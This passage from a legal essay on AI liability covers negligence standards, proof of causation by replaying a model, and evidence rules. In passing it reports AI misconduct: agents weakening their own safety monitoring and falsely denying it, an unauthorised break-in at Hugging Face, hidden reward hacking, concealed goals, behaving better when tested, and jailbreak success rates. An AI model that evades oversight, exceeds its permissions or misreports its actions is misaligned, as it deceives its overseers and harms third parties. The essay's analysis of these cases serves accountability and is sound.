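Jurors seldom see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. When the probability is uncertain, they may pay more attention to how the company made its decision, including whether it looked for the danger and how it responded to the results. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to test for misuse and autonomous misbehaviour and to discuss the risks adequately before major decisions. A court could enforce these duties without settling the probability, but a company could discuss the risks at length, document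 the discussion and still make a reckless choice.

### Naming the missing precaution

The plaintiff usually has to name a specific precaution the developer should have taken, because the costs and benefits of simply being "more careful" can't be compared. She must also show that the precaution would have prevented her injury, which nobody can check unless the precaution is specific.

Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's invoices empties a stranger's bank account. The stranger could argue that the developer should have made the agent get human approval for payments, a cheap precaution that would probably have stopped the transfer. If the agent could bypass the approval step, she might have to argue instead that the developer should have done more testing. She would need to show that the extra tests would have revealed the agent's tendency to steal and that the developer could have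 done something about it. When a car's brakes fail, an engineer can usually point to a better part, but no known training method makes a model reliably safe, so her expert may only be able to suggest methods that might have helped.

Weil concludes that when current science can't predict or prevent a model's behaviour, "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises a similar doubt about AI agents that remain dangerous even when companies use them with reasonable care.

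Ramakrishnan replies that the plaintiff can name the release itself as the careless act. He cites the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks such a defence would invite punitive damages. The developers he studied say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

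The outcome of *Bolton* is less helpful to him. A cricket ball hit Bessie Stone in the road outside the ground, and she lost her case. Batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years, and the judges thought a reasonable club could disregard such a small chance. A jury might treat a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe the same way, even though the Hand formula would give great weight to the size of the loss.

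Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. The malfunction alone would get the case to a jury. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. He reasons that the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. Like *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule is weak when even careful developers can't prevent the behaviour.

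In products liability, a plaintiff must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger in order to prove a design defect under the Third Restatement. For an AI agent, this might be the same model with fewer permissions or a filter on its outputs. Ramakrishnan worries that products liability draws jurors' attention to the finished product and away from the developer's procedures, such as a decision to cut testing short.

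The approach depends on whether the court considers the system a product or a service. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two scholars drafting the American Law Institute's principles on AI, argues that courts lack a developed theory for deciding which it is, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, would classify frontier models as products. It would also have courts consider the developer's control mechanisms, safety protocols and testing before release when deciding whether a model was defective. This would partly address Ramakrishnan's worry about procedures.

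### What the rest of the industry does

A developer will often say in its defence that it did what its competitors do. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecasts, and most tug owners didn't supply one. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

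Custom is therefore more useful to plaintiffs than to defendants. A developer looks careless if it skips a test that its competitors run. Even if they skip it too, a victim can still win by showing that a suitable test was available, affordable and effective.

So few companies develop frontier models that together they could lower the industry's customary standard of care. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. But if several developers adopted similar clauses, one careless release could weaken everyone's practice, and all of them could then say they had followed industry custom. *The T.J. Hooper* gives courts the authority to reject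 that argument.

### A company's own promises

Several developers, including OpenAI, have published frameworks since 2023. Each framework describes which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the test results in a system card.

Both plaintiffs and defendants can use these documents. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI said GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, and cited its published safety scorecard. The family alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). Plaintiffs in a related case allege that Microsoft knew OpenAI had cut the testing short but still approved the release through a joint safety board.

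If a company's framework promised a safeguard that the company then left out, the plaintiff can name that safeguard as a precaution the company itself considered feasible. Courts generally let juries consider a company's internal rules but don't treat every breach of them as negligence, partly because doing so would punish companies for setting high standards.

Ramakrishnan would give more weight to the promises that several developers have made to the US and other governments to guard against models that behave in harmful ways. He argues that these governments sought the promises partly to protect the public, and may have regulated less because of them. Courts could therefore stop developers from denying that they have a duty to take such care. He accepts that this would extend the usual rule, which protects people who relied on a promise, because most victims will never have heard of these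 promises.

If promises carry legal weight, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise less. The fear of creating evidence already discourages testing, and it also affects what companies record after an accident. Michael Celone of MIT and five co-authors argue that this fear leads companies to analyze the causes too little, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026). Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, but that protection often doesn't cover the investigation that led to the repairs.

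### Statutes and technical standards

A developer's breach of a safety statute helps a plaintiff most if legislators meant the statute to protect people like her from the kind of harm she suffered. Even then, California's SB 53 may not help her much, because it holds developers only to their own published plans. The duty of care in the Senate draft could help her more.

Voluntary standards can also influence a court. Kierans and colleagues argue that the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, may already carry legal weight, since courts judge companies by reasonable practice, not merely common practice. They propose requiring developers to record how they traded risks against other goals, and why. But the framework mainly describes how an organisation should manage risk. It sets no level of safety that a model must reach, so a company could follow it diligently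 and still release a dangerous model.

Kierans and colleagues consider aviation a better example. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to keep records throughout the software's life, and regulators can audit them. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. AI developers could copy the record-keeping, but not all of the tracing, because nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line.

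### Should AI engineers have professional duties?

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) blames many AI harms on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She would require a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical and ethical standards for different fields and discipline its own members. In principle, an engineer could cite those standards to refuse a manager who wanted to skip a safety test.

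Professional status could also change how courts judge carelessness. A doctor who follows accepted medical practice is usually not negligent, even if a jury would have preferred something safer. If courts treated AI engineers the same way, industry custom would be a much stronger defence than it was in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Courts occasionally find doctors negligent even when they followed their profession's usual practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a patient lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye specialists didn't routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court held the doctors negligent because the test was cheap and harmless, but few other courts have followed the ruling.

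Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, takes a more gradual approach in *AI Malpractice* (2024). He thinks a standard based on professional custom suits work that experts reasonably disagree about. For now he favours strict liability, because society doesn't yet depend on AI as it does on medicine. Later, courts could apply ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on basic methods, and the custom-based standard where they don't.

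Choi's caution seems justified. Medicine has licensing boards, and its practitioners work for thousands of employers. But many leading AI researchers, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, have close professional and social ties to the few companies building frontier models. If those researchers defined accepted practice, the companies would have considerable influence over the standard courts held them to.

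### The Institute's drafts and the "Reasonable Agent"

The American Law Institute could give judges a more independent account of reasonable care, but it has not published its drafts on AI. Its advisers and members met to discuss a draft on 26 June 2026, according to the event page for *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project is not on the *ALI Reporter* (2026) list of those whose drafts members approved at their annual meeting in May.

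Geistfeld's public comments give some idea of the project's direction. In a podcast that Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) summarises, he discussed testing, monitoring and guardrails as parts of reasonable care, along with the growing importance of industry best practices. He said the project aims to work out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require".

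*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a more specific "Reasonable Agent" standard, partly in response to an incident involving the World Economic Forum in Davos. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings there. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Under Yao's standard, an agent would need its user's approval before doing anything that was irreversible, was legally or financially significant, or affected other people. It would have to show its sources and how uncertain it was, and check from time to time that it was still pursuing the user's goals. The developer or the company deploying the agent would also have to keep logs that nobody could secretly alter. If the logs were missing, a court could hold that against whoever controlled them.

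One advantage of Yao's standard is that jurors could check for these features without understanding machine learning. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) makes a similar proposal, that courts use a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. But a system can have a safeguard that doesn't work. An approval step does little if users click through it by habit, or if the user is a terrorist who wants the agent to continue. It is also irrelevant if a model escapes from a laboratory before it has users. Yao's standard would therefore address many ordinary accidents with AI agents but only some of the routes to catastrophe.

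### Where the laboratories differ

AI agents already differ in when they require a user's approval. In 2026 Yao reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could require approval before editing files, running commands or using the network. OpenAI's Codex restricted what the agent could access and required approval for riskier operations. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a schedule and sends messages on its user's behalf, could act for long periods after a single permission prompt at setup. These differences would help a plaintiff show that a safer design was feasible. But Yao notes that the coding agents' controls address technical risks, and that a court might also care whether an agent needs approval before making a payment or publishing an accusation.

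Companies have also differed in how carefully they report their safety tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published the equivalent document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model came out, and xAI took more than a month to publish one for Grok 4. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so a late report could breach the statute as well as depart from good practice.

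In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use for biological weapons because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent. Neither company had firm evidence at the time that its model crossed the danger threshold. A plaintiff could cite these decisions as evidence of an emerging custom of adding safeguards when test results are unclear.

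Several developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Ramakrishnan observes that developers use these rules in training and now have substantial, though imperfect, control over how a model answers sensitive questions, such as what dose of a medicine is safe. A developer would therefore struggle to convince a jury that it had no influence over an answer that its own rules covered.

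### What researchers could measure

Courts need to know how much a safeguard helps and what burden it imposes. In early 2025, Anthropic published unusually complete figures for filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, attempts to get past the model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7%, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. These figures would help a plaintiff argue that a competitor should have used something similar. An expert applying the Hand formula would also have to estimate how often a successful attempt leads to harm.

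Researchers could do the same for alternative designs by building two versions of a system that differ in one safeguard and giving both the same tasks. The results would be most useful if they were dated. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, objects that judges and juries without technical expertise set the standard of care only after someone has been hurt. By then, a safeguard that was experimental when the developer released its model may look obvious. A public record of the results would show which methods were available at the time, and would protect careful developers as well as injured people.

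Tests need known error rates because the error rate can determine whether a developer was careless to skip a test. The $2 million test described earlier would cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.1% if it caught two-thirds of the dangerous models and the developer then fixed or withheld them. If it caught only one-third, it would cut the risk to 0.2% and be worth $1 million. If either version cost $1.5 million, a developer would be careless to skip the first but not the second.

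False alarms also add to the cost of a test. Suppose the better test also led the developer to wrongly hold back 5% of safe models, at a cost of $20 million each. The expected cost of using the test would rise by about $1 million, to $2.5 million, and the developer could reasonably decline to use it.

Researchers could also explain the limits of a test that finds no failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, researchers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. A rate just under that would still produce nearly 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be even higher if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

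Courts will trust this evidence more if some of it comes from people who don't work for the developers. Independent researchers would need enough access to run the tests themselves, because the failures that matter most in a lawsuit may not be visible in a company's published averages.

### Could a standard protect weak practice?

Complying with a standard doesn't normally guarantee that a developer will win in court, but a certificate or a page of passed tests may impress a jury that can't judge the technical dispute. Developers know the most about the subject and will probably help write the standards, so they could end up certifying what they already do.

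According to research cited by Kierans and colleagues, Japan's system of nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", and serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. A frontier developer could similarly complete every required test and still ignore a danger that none of them covered.

Having no standards would also protect weak practice, because each victim would have to build a case from scratch. Kierans and colleagues argue that detailed documentation lowers the legal risk for responsible developers, which gives them a reason to support it. Standards would protect weak practice most if a legislature gave full immunity to developers who comply. It could instead let a developer rely on compliance only for the risks the standard tested, and only if the developer had no later evidence that the test missed something.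 A company that passed an outdated test for biological risk would then have no automatic defence if its own staff had already found a way to make the model fail.

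## Can a court establish what caused a model's behaviour?

A careless developer isn't liable for an injury that its carelessness didn't cause. In the case of the invoice agent that emptied a stranger's bank account, a jury might agree that the developer should have made the agent get human approval for payments. The victim would still have to prove that the transfer caused her loss, that the missing approval step caused the transfer, and that theft was a foreseeable kind of harm. She could probably prove the loss with her bank statements, and reports of similar thefts could show that this one was foreseeable. The link between the developer's choice and the agent's action is usually harder to prove, because an agent's code contains no instruction to steal.

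### From the model's action to the injury

When an agent acts by itself, its log and the victim's records may show clearly enough that it did the damage. It may be harder to find out whose agent it was. For example, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

The causal link is weaker when a person acts on something a model wrote. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. He had told a chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. A civil claimant would normally also have to show that he would not have gone ahead without it.

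Technical advice raises a similar problem. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the developer could argue that the terrorist would have found the method in a library anyway. To help test this claim, an expert could give volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, let half of them use the model, and compare how many in each half succeed.

### Running the model again

An expert with a saved copy of a model can come close to rerunning an incident thousands of times, which crash investigators can't do with a driver. The expert gives the copy the same instructions and tools in a sealed environment, first without the safeguard that was missing and then with it. A model's output is usually partly random, so the runs differ, and the expert counts how many end in harm under each condition.

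Suppose harm occurs in 60 of 10,000 runs without the safeguard and in 20 of 10,000 with it. At most 20 of the 60 harmful runs would still have caused harm with the safeguard, so it would have prevented at least 40. The probability that its absence caused a given harm is therefore at least 40/60, or 67%, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". The true figure could be higher, because the safeguard might cause harm in a few runs that would otherwise have gone well.

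The number of runs matters as well as the ratio between the two rates. The last column below gives the ratio's 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how much chance could have affected it.

| Runs of each version | Harmful without safeguard | Harmful with safeguard | Probability of causation | Range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 2 | At least 67% | 0.6 to 15 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 20 | At least 67% | 1.8 to 5.0 |
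| 16,000 | 96 | 32 | At least 67% | 2.0 to 4.5 |

With 1,000 runs, the range includes ratios below 1, so the safeguard might have made harm more likely. No court should rely on that result. The 10,000-run experiment is much better, but its range starts slightly below 2, the point at which the guaranteed probability of causation falls to 50%. A jury could still accept it, because civil law doesn't require 95% confidence. The developer's lawyers would certainly mention the range, but a few thousand more runs could move all of it above 2.

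### The doubling rule from drug cases

Courts already use this arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. In a 1995 case about whether Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, had caused birth defects, a federal appeals court required statistical evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. If a drug exactly doubles a risk, half of the injuries among the people who took it would have happened anyway, so nobody can say the drug probably caused any particular injury. Some courts accept a smaller increase if other evidence points to the drug, for example because doctors have ruled out the other usual causes.

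In a replay, the expert decides which runs get the safeguard, so nothing else should differ between runs with it and runs without it. Most drug studies lack this advantage, because people who take a drug may differ from those who don't, and that difference may explain their injuries.

The replay must still resemble the incident, so the expert needs the version of the model that did the harm, with the same instructions, permissions and settings. The safeguard has to be one the developer could have used at the time. Other people and systems have to react as they did originally, which may be impossible to arrange. For example, many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident used a shared message board, so replaying only one agent would leave out whatever the others had posted there.

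A model might also behave better in a replay because it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of this recognition in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The ratio would stay the same if recognition reduced harm by the same proportion in both versions, but nobody could assume that.

The doubling rule makes it hard for victims to prove causation when each safeguard is weak. If a safeguard cuts the harmful runs from 60 to 40, the probability of causation is at least 33%, which is not enough on its own to win the case. A developer could leave out three such safeguards and defend each omission separately. If each one cut the remaining harm by a third, all three together would reduce the harmful runs from 60 to about 18, raising the probability to at least 70%. A plaintiff who can show that a reasonable developer would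 have used all three should therefore test them together. Some states let patients collect part of their damages when they lost a chance of recovery because of a doctor's mistake, but courts have mostly confined that rule to medicine.

Very rare failures make replays expensive. If harm occurred in six of every million runs without the safeguard, an expert would need about 16 million runs with the safeguard and 16 million without it to match the precision in the table's last row. At a dollar a run, that would cost $32 million. The expert could save money by starting from a later point in the incident, when harm was already likely, but could then test only safeguards that would have acted after that point.

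### What the logs can prove

Yao would make the log of an agent's interactions the main evidence in court. The log would record the user's instructions, the agent's outputs, tool calls and intermediate reasoning, and changes to the system, all with timestamps. The court would check whether the harmful step served a goal the user had set, whether the agent had permission to take it, and whether it was risky enough to need fresh approval.

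In one of Yao's examples, from February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs and write blog posts, and had not reviewed this one. A log could show that blogging was authorised and that nobody had asked for the attack, but it would take an experiment to find out whether different training would have prevented it.

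### Does the written reasoning give the real cause?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This record is sometimes informative, though it may seem more conclusive than it is. In Okamoto and colleagues' printer-toner experiment, the models that broke the environmental regulation nearly always mentioned it. This is good evidence that they had taken the rule into account, but weaker evidence of why they broke it.

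In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that the models could exploit to earn undeserved rewards. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

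These results may be too pessimistic about serious incidents, because a model can use a hint without writing down its reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their aims from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning. A long cyberattack would probably be that hard. But OpenAI found the same year that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it. A developer's training methods can therefore make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence long before any lawsuit.

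According to Roll Call, Marius Hobbhahn's recommendations to senators included preserving agents' recorded reasoning. An investigator could then check that reasoning against replays. For example, if an agent wrote that it took a password because its deadline was close, the investigator could remove the deadline from the replays and see whether the agent took the password less often.

A model's later explanation of its behaviour deserves even less trust. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The logs could show that the denial was false, but evidently not why the agent had acted as it did.

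### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find the internal processes that produce a model's answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, and when they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is strong evidence of cause, because changing the suspected cause changed the answer.

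"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of its own arithmetic. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one internal route and working out the last digit along another. When asked to explain, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much simpler than a week of work by an agent. Yao thinks interpretability isn't yet reliable enough for a court to depend on. That seems right if interpretability is the only evidence, but it could still suggest a cause for an expert to test by replay.

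### Tracing behaviour to training data

A plaintiff may want to blame a model's behaviour on what the developer taught it. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of words of training text in seconds for passages that match a model's answer exactly. A match shows where the model could have learned something, but the model might have given the same answer without that passage if thousands of other documents made the same point.

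Searching for matching text can also miss the cause. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, built on the same base model, on those lists. After training, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from about 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls.

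The best evidence of cause comes from training the model again with different data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it for a security class, so the comparison isolates the cause well. Repeating a frontier model's full training for one lawsuit would cost far too much, but repeating a short final stage might not.

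### How specific must the warning be?

Proximate cause depends partly on how a court describes the harm. Almost anyone could foresee that an AI agent might do something harmful, so developers would nearly always lose on this point if courts described the harm that broadly. Victims would nearly always lose if courts described it as the exact sequence of commands in the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody could have predicted. A more sensible description would be that agents under pressure to complete a cybersecurity test might break into systems they had no permission to enter.

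Courts usually require the kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but not every detail of how it happened. In the British case *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't.

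Yao discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when individual failures are not. Yao accepts that this helps show that a developer owed some duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide blame among several parties. The argument also leaves the class of foreseeable failures very wide, though propensity evaluations could narrow it. If a developer's own tests had shown a model using stolen passwords to finish its work, the developer could hardly call a later theft of passwords unforeseeable, even if the model used them against a different kind of target.

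### Misuse and persistent attackers

When a user deliberately misuses a model, the developer can blame the user, and a court may accept that defence if the misuse was unforeseeable. Even if the misuse was foreseeable, the victim still has to show that a missing safeguard would have stopped it.

The probability that missing filters caused an attack to succeed depends on how persistent the attacker is. Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of attempts to get past a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. If an attacker tried once and succeeded against a model without filters, the probability that their absence caused the success is at least 95%. If the attacker could make ten attempts, each with an independent 4.4% chance of beating the filters, the chance of at least one success would be 36%, and the probability of causation would fall to about 64%. With sixteen attempts, it would fall below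 50%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and companies can close their accounts, so an expert should test the whole defence against a persistent attacker.

A model's output can also lead to harm through someone's carelessness. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The judge penalised the lawyers. Yao would shift more responsibility to the developer if its product presented invented sources as genuine and gave no sign of uncertainty.

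Krook describes people who might not know they were contributing to a crime. An AI agent could hire one person through an online labour platform to collect a package and another to deliver it, without telling either what was inside. If neither had reason to suspect anything, their involvement should do little to protect a developer that could have foreseen the scheme.

### When several companies contributed

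An injury can have more than one cause in fact. Suppose a developer left out a safeguard and a hospital using the developer's model switched off an approval step. With neither protection, harm occurs in 60 of 10,000 runs. The developer's safeguard alone would reduce that to 20, and the hospital's approval step alone to 15. The probability of causation is therefore at least 67% for the developer's omission and 75% for the hospital's. These figures can add up to more than 100% because either protection could have prevented the same injury. A court could hold both liable and then divide the damages between them.

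The comparison fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If agents from two companies independently shut down a power station, removing one agent changes nothing, so the replay would suggest that neither caused the blackout. Courts have long made an exception for such cases, beginning with separate fires that merged and burned down a house. They also make an exception for missing evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he wasn't responsible.

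Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a causal graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved. In one of their examples, an agent told to report on market trends creates other agents to copy protected material. The graph would trace the copying back through the agents to the choices of the developer, the company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user. It would help a jury follow a complicated case, but somebody would still have to supply evidence for each causal link.

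Yao compares a user who sets only a general goal to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client isn't normally liable for the methods the contractor chooses. On this view, someone who asks an agent to arrange a meeting is not responsible for an unexpected crime the agent commits to do so, but someone who knowingly gave the agent unlimited powers might be. Senator Hawley's announced plan would similarly divide liability, holding AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

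### Getting evidence out of the company

Most of the evidence belongs to the developer. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, as long as the burden is proportionate to the case. Trade secrets aren't automatically exempt, but the judge can restrict them to outside lawyers and experts, or require the experts to inspect them in a secure room. Lawyers suing Toyota over sudden acceleration used such an arrangement to have a software expert examine its engine-control code, and in 2013 his testimony helped persuade an Oklahoma jury that the software was at fault.

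Courts have already ordered large disclosures about AI. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in the copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and others. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

Conversations with a model may not be enough to establish what caused its behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This was a single exercise with a planted goal, but it gives plaintiffs a good argument for demanding deeper access. The developer could reduce the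 risk of theft of the model by letting the plaintiffs' expert run tests on the developer's own secured computers.

A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records after that, federal judges can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. Judges can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Yao proposes a broader inference from missing logs, which would also apply to a company that never built an adequate logging system.

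### Will the judge let the expert testify?

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), an earlier stage of the Bendectin case, the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

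A well-designed replay should do fairly well on the admissibility test, because the other side can repeat it and ordinary statistics give its margin of error. The judge's main concern would probably be whether the replay matched the incident. An interpretability expert would find the test harder to meet, because few interpretability methods have known error rates on models of the relevant size.

A court could exclude expert testimony based on a company's pre-release safety tests if the test conditions differ too much from ordinary use. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with large doses of a chemical to argue that small exposures had promoted an electrician's lung cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their opinions because the gap between the data and the conclusion was too great. A developer could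 make the same argument about a test in which researchers gave a model an artificial reason to commit blackmail. The plaintiff's expert would need evidence that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California state courts, where specialists generally have to accept a new scientific technique before a jury can hear evidence based on it. California judges may therefore be slower than federal judges to admit interpretability evidence.

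### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Investigators will increasingly use AI to examine AI, since no person could read every log from 10,000 agents. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert relies on an AI tool. The rule doesn't clearly apply when an ordinary employee presents the tool's output. For example, a manager could testify that an AI system had searched the logs and found no sign of a break-in, without knowing how reliable the system was.

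Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the same reliability requirements. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and rewrote it to cover only AI. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and would require the party using it to notify the other side.

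Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether it needed the rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

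Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different solution from Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them as proof that it was true. Bellin would extend the rule to statements by AI, with exceptions for those that courts have good reason to admit. This would suit an agent's explanation of its own conduct, because a company could not simply have an employee repeat the agent's denial, which could be as false as the one OpenAI disclosed. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and lawyers can't cross-examine an AI process.

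### Europe makes proof easier

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether software is one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Products released earlier stay under the previous rules, but a substantial update can count as a new product.

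If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can, at her request, order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, a company may have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it holds.

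The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will presume some of this in the following situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
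| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last presumption could help most in AI cases. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of technical complexity and says a claimant need not explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. It also notes that national courts often require a high degree of probability. A replay that gave a 67% probability of causation might not meet that standard but would still show that the link was likely. The company could then try to rebut the presumption, perhaps with a larger replay.

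The directive also helps victims of misuse, since a company's liability isn't reduced merely because a third party contributed to the damage. A company can avoid liability, however, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Showing that the company itself missed the defect isn't enough. Developers of unpredictable models are likely to rely on this defence.

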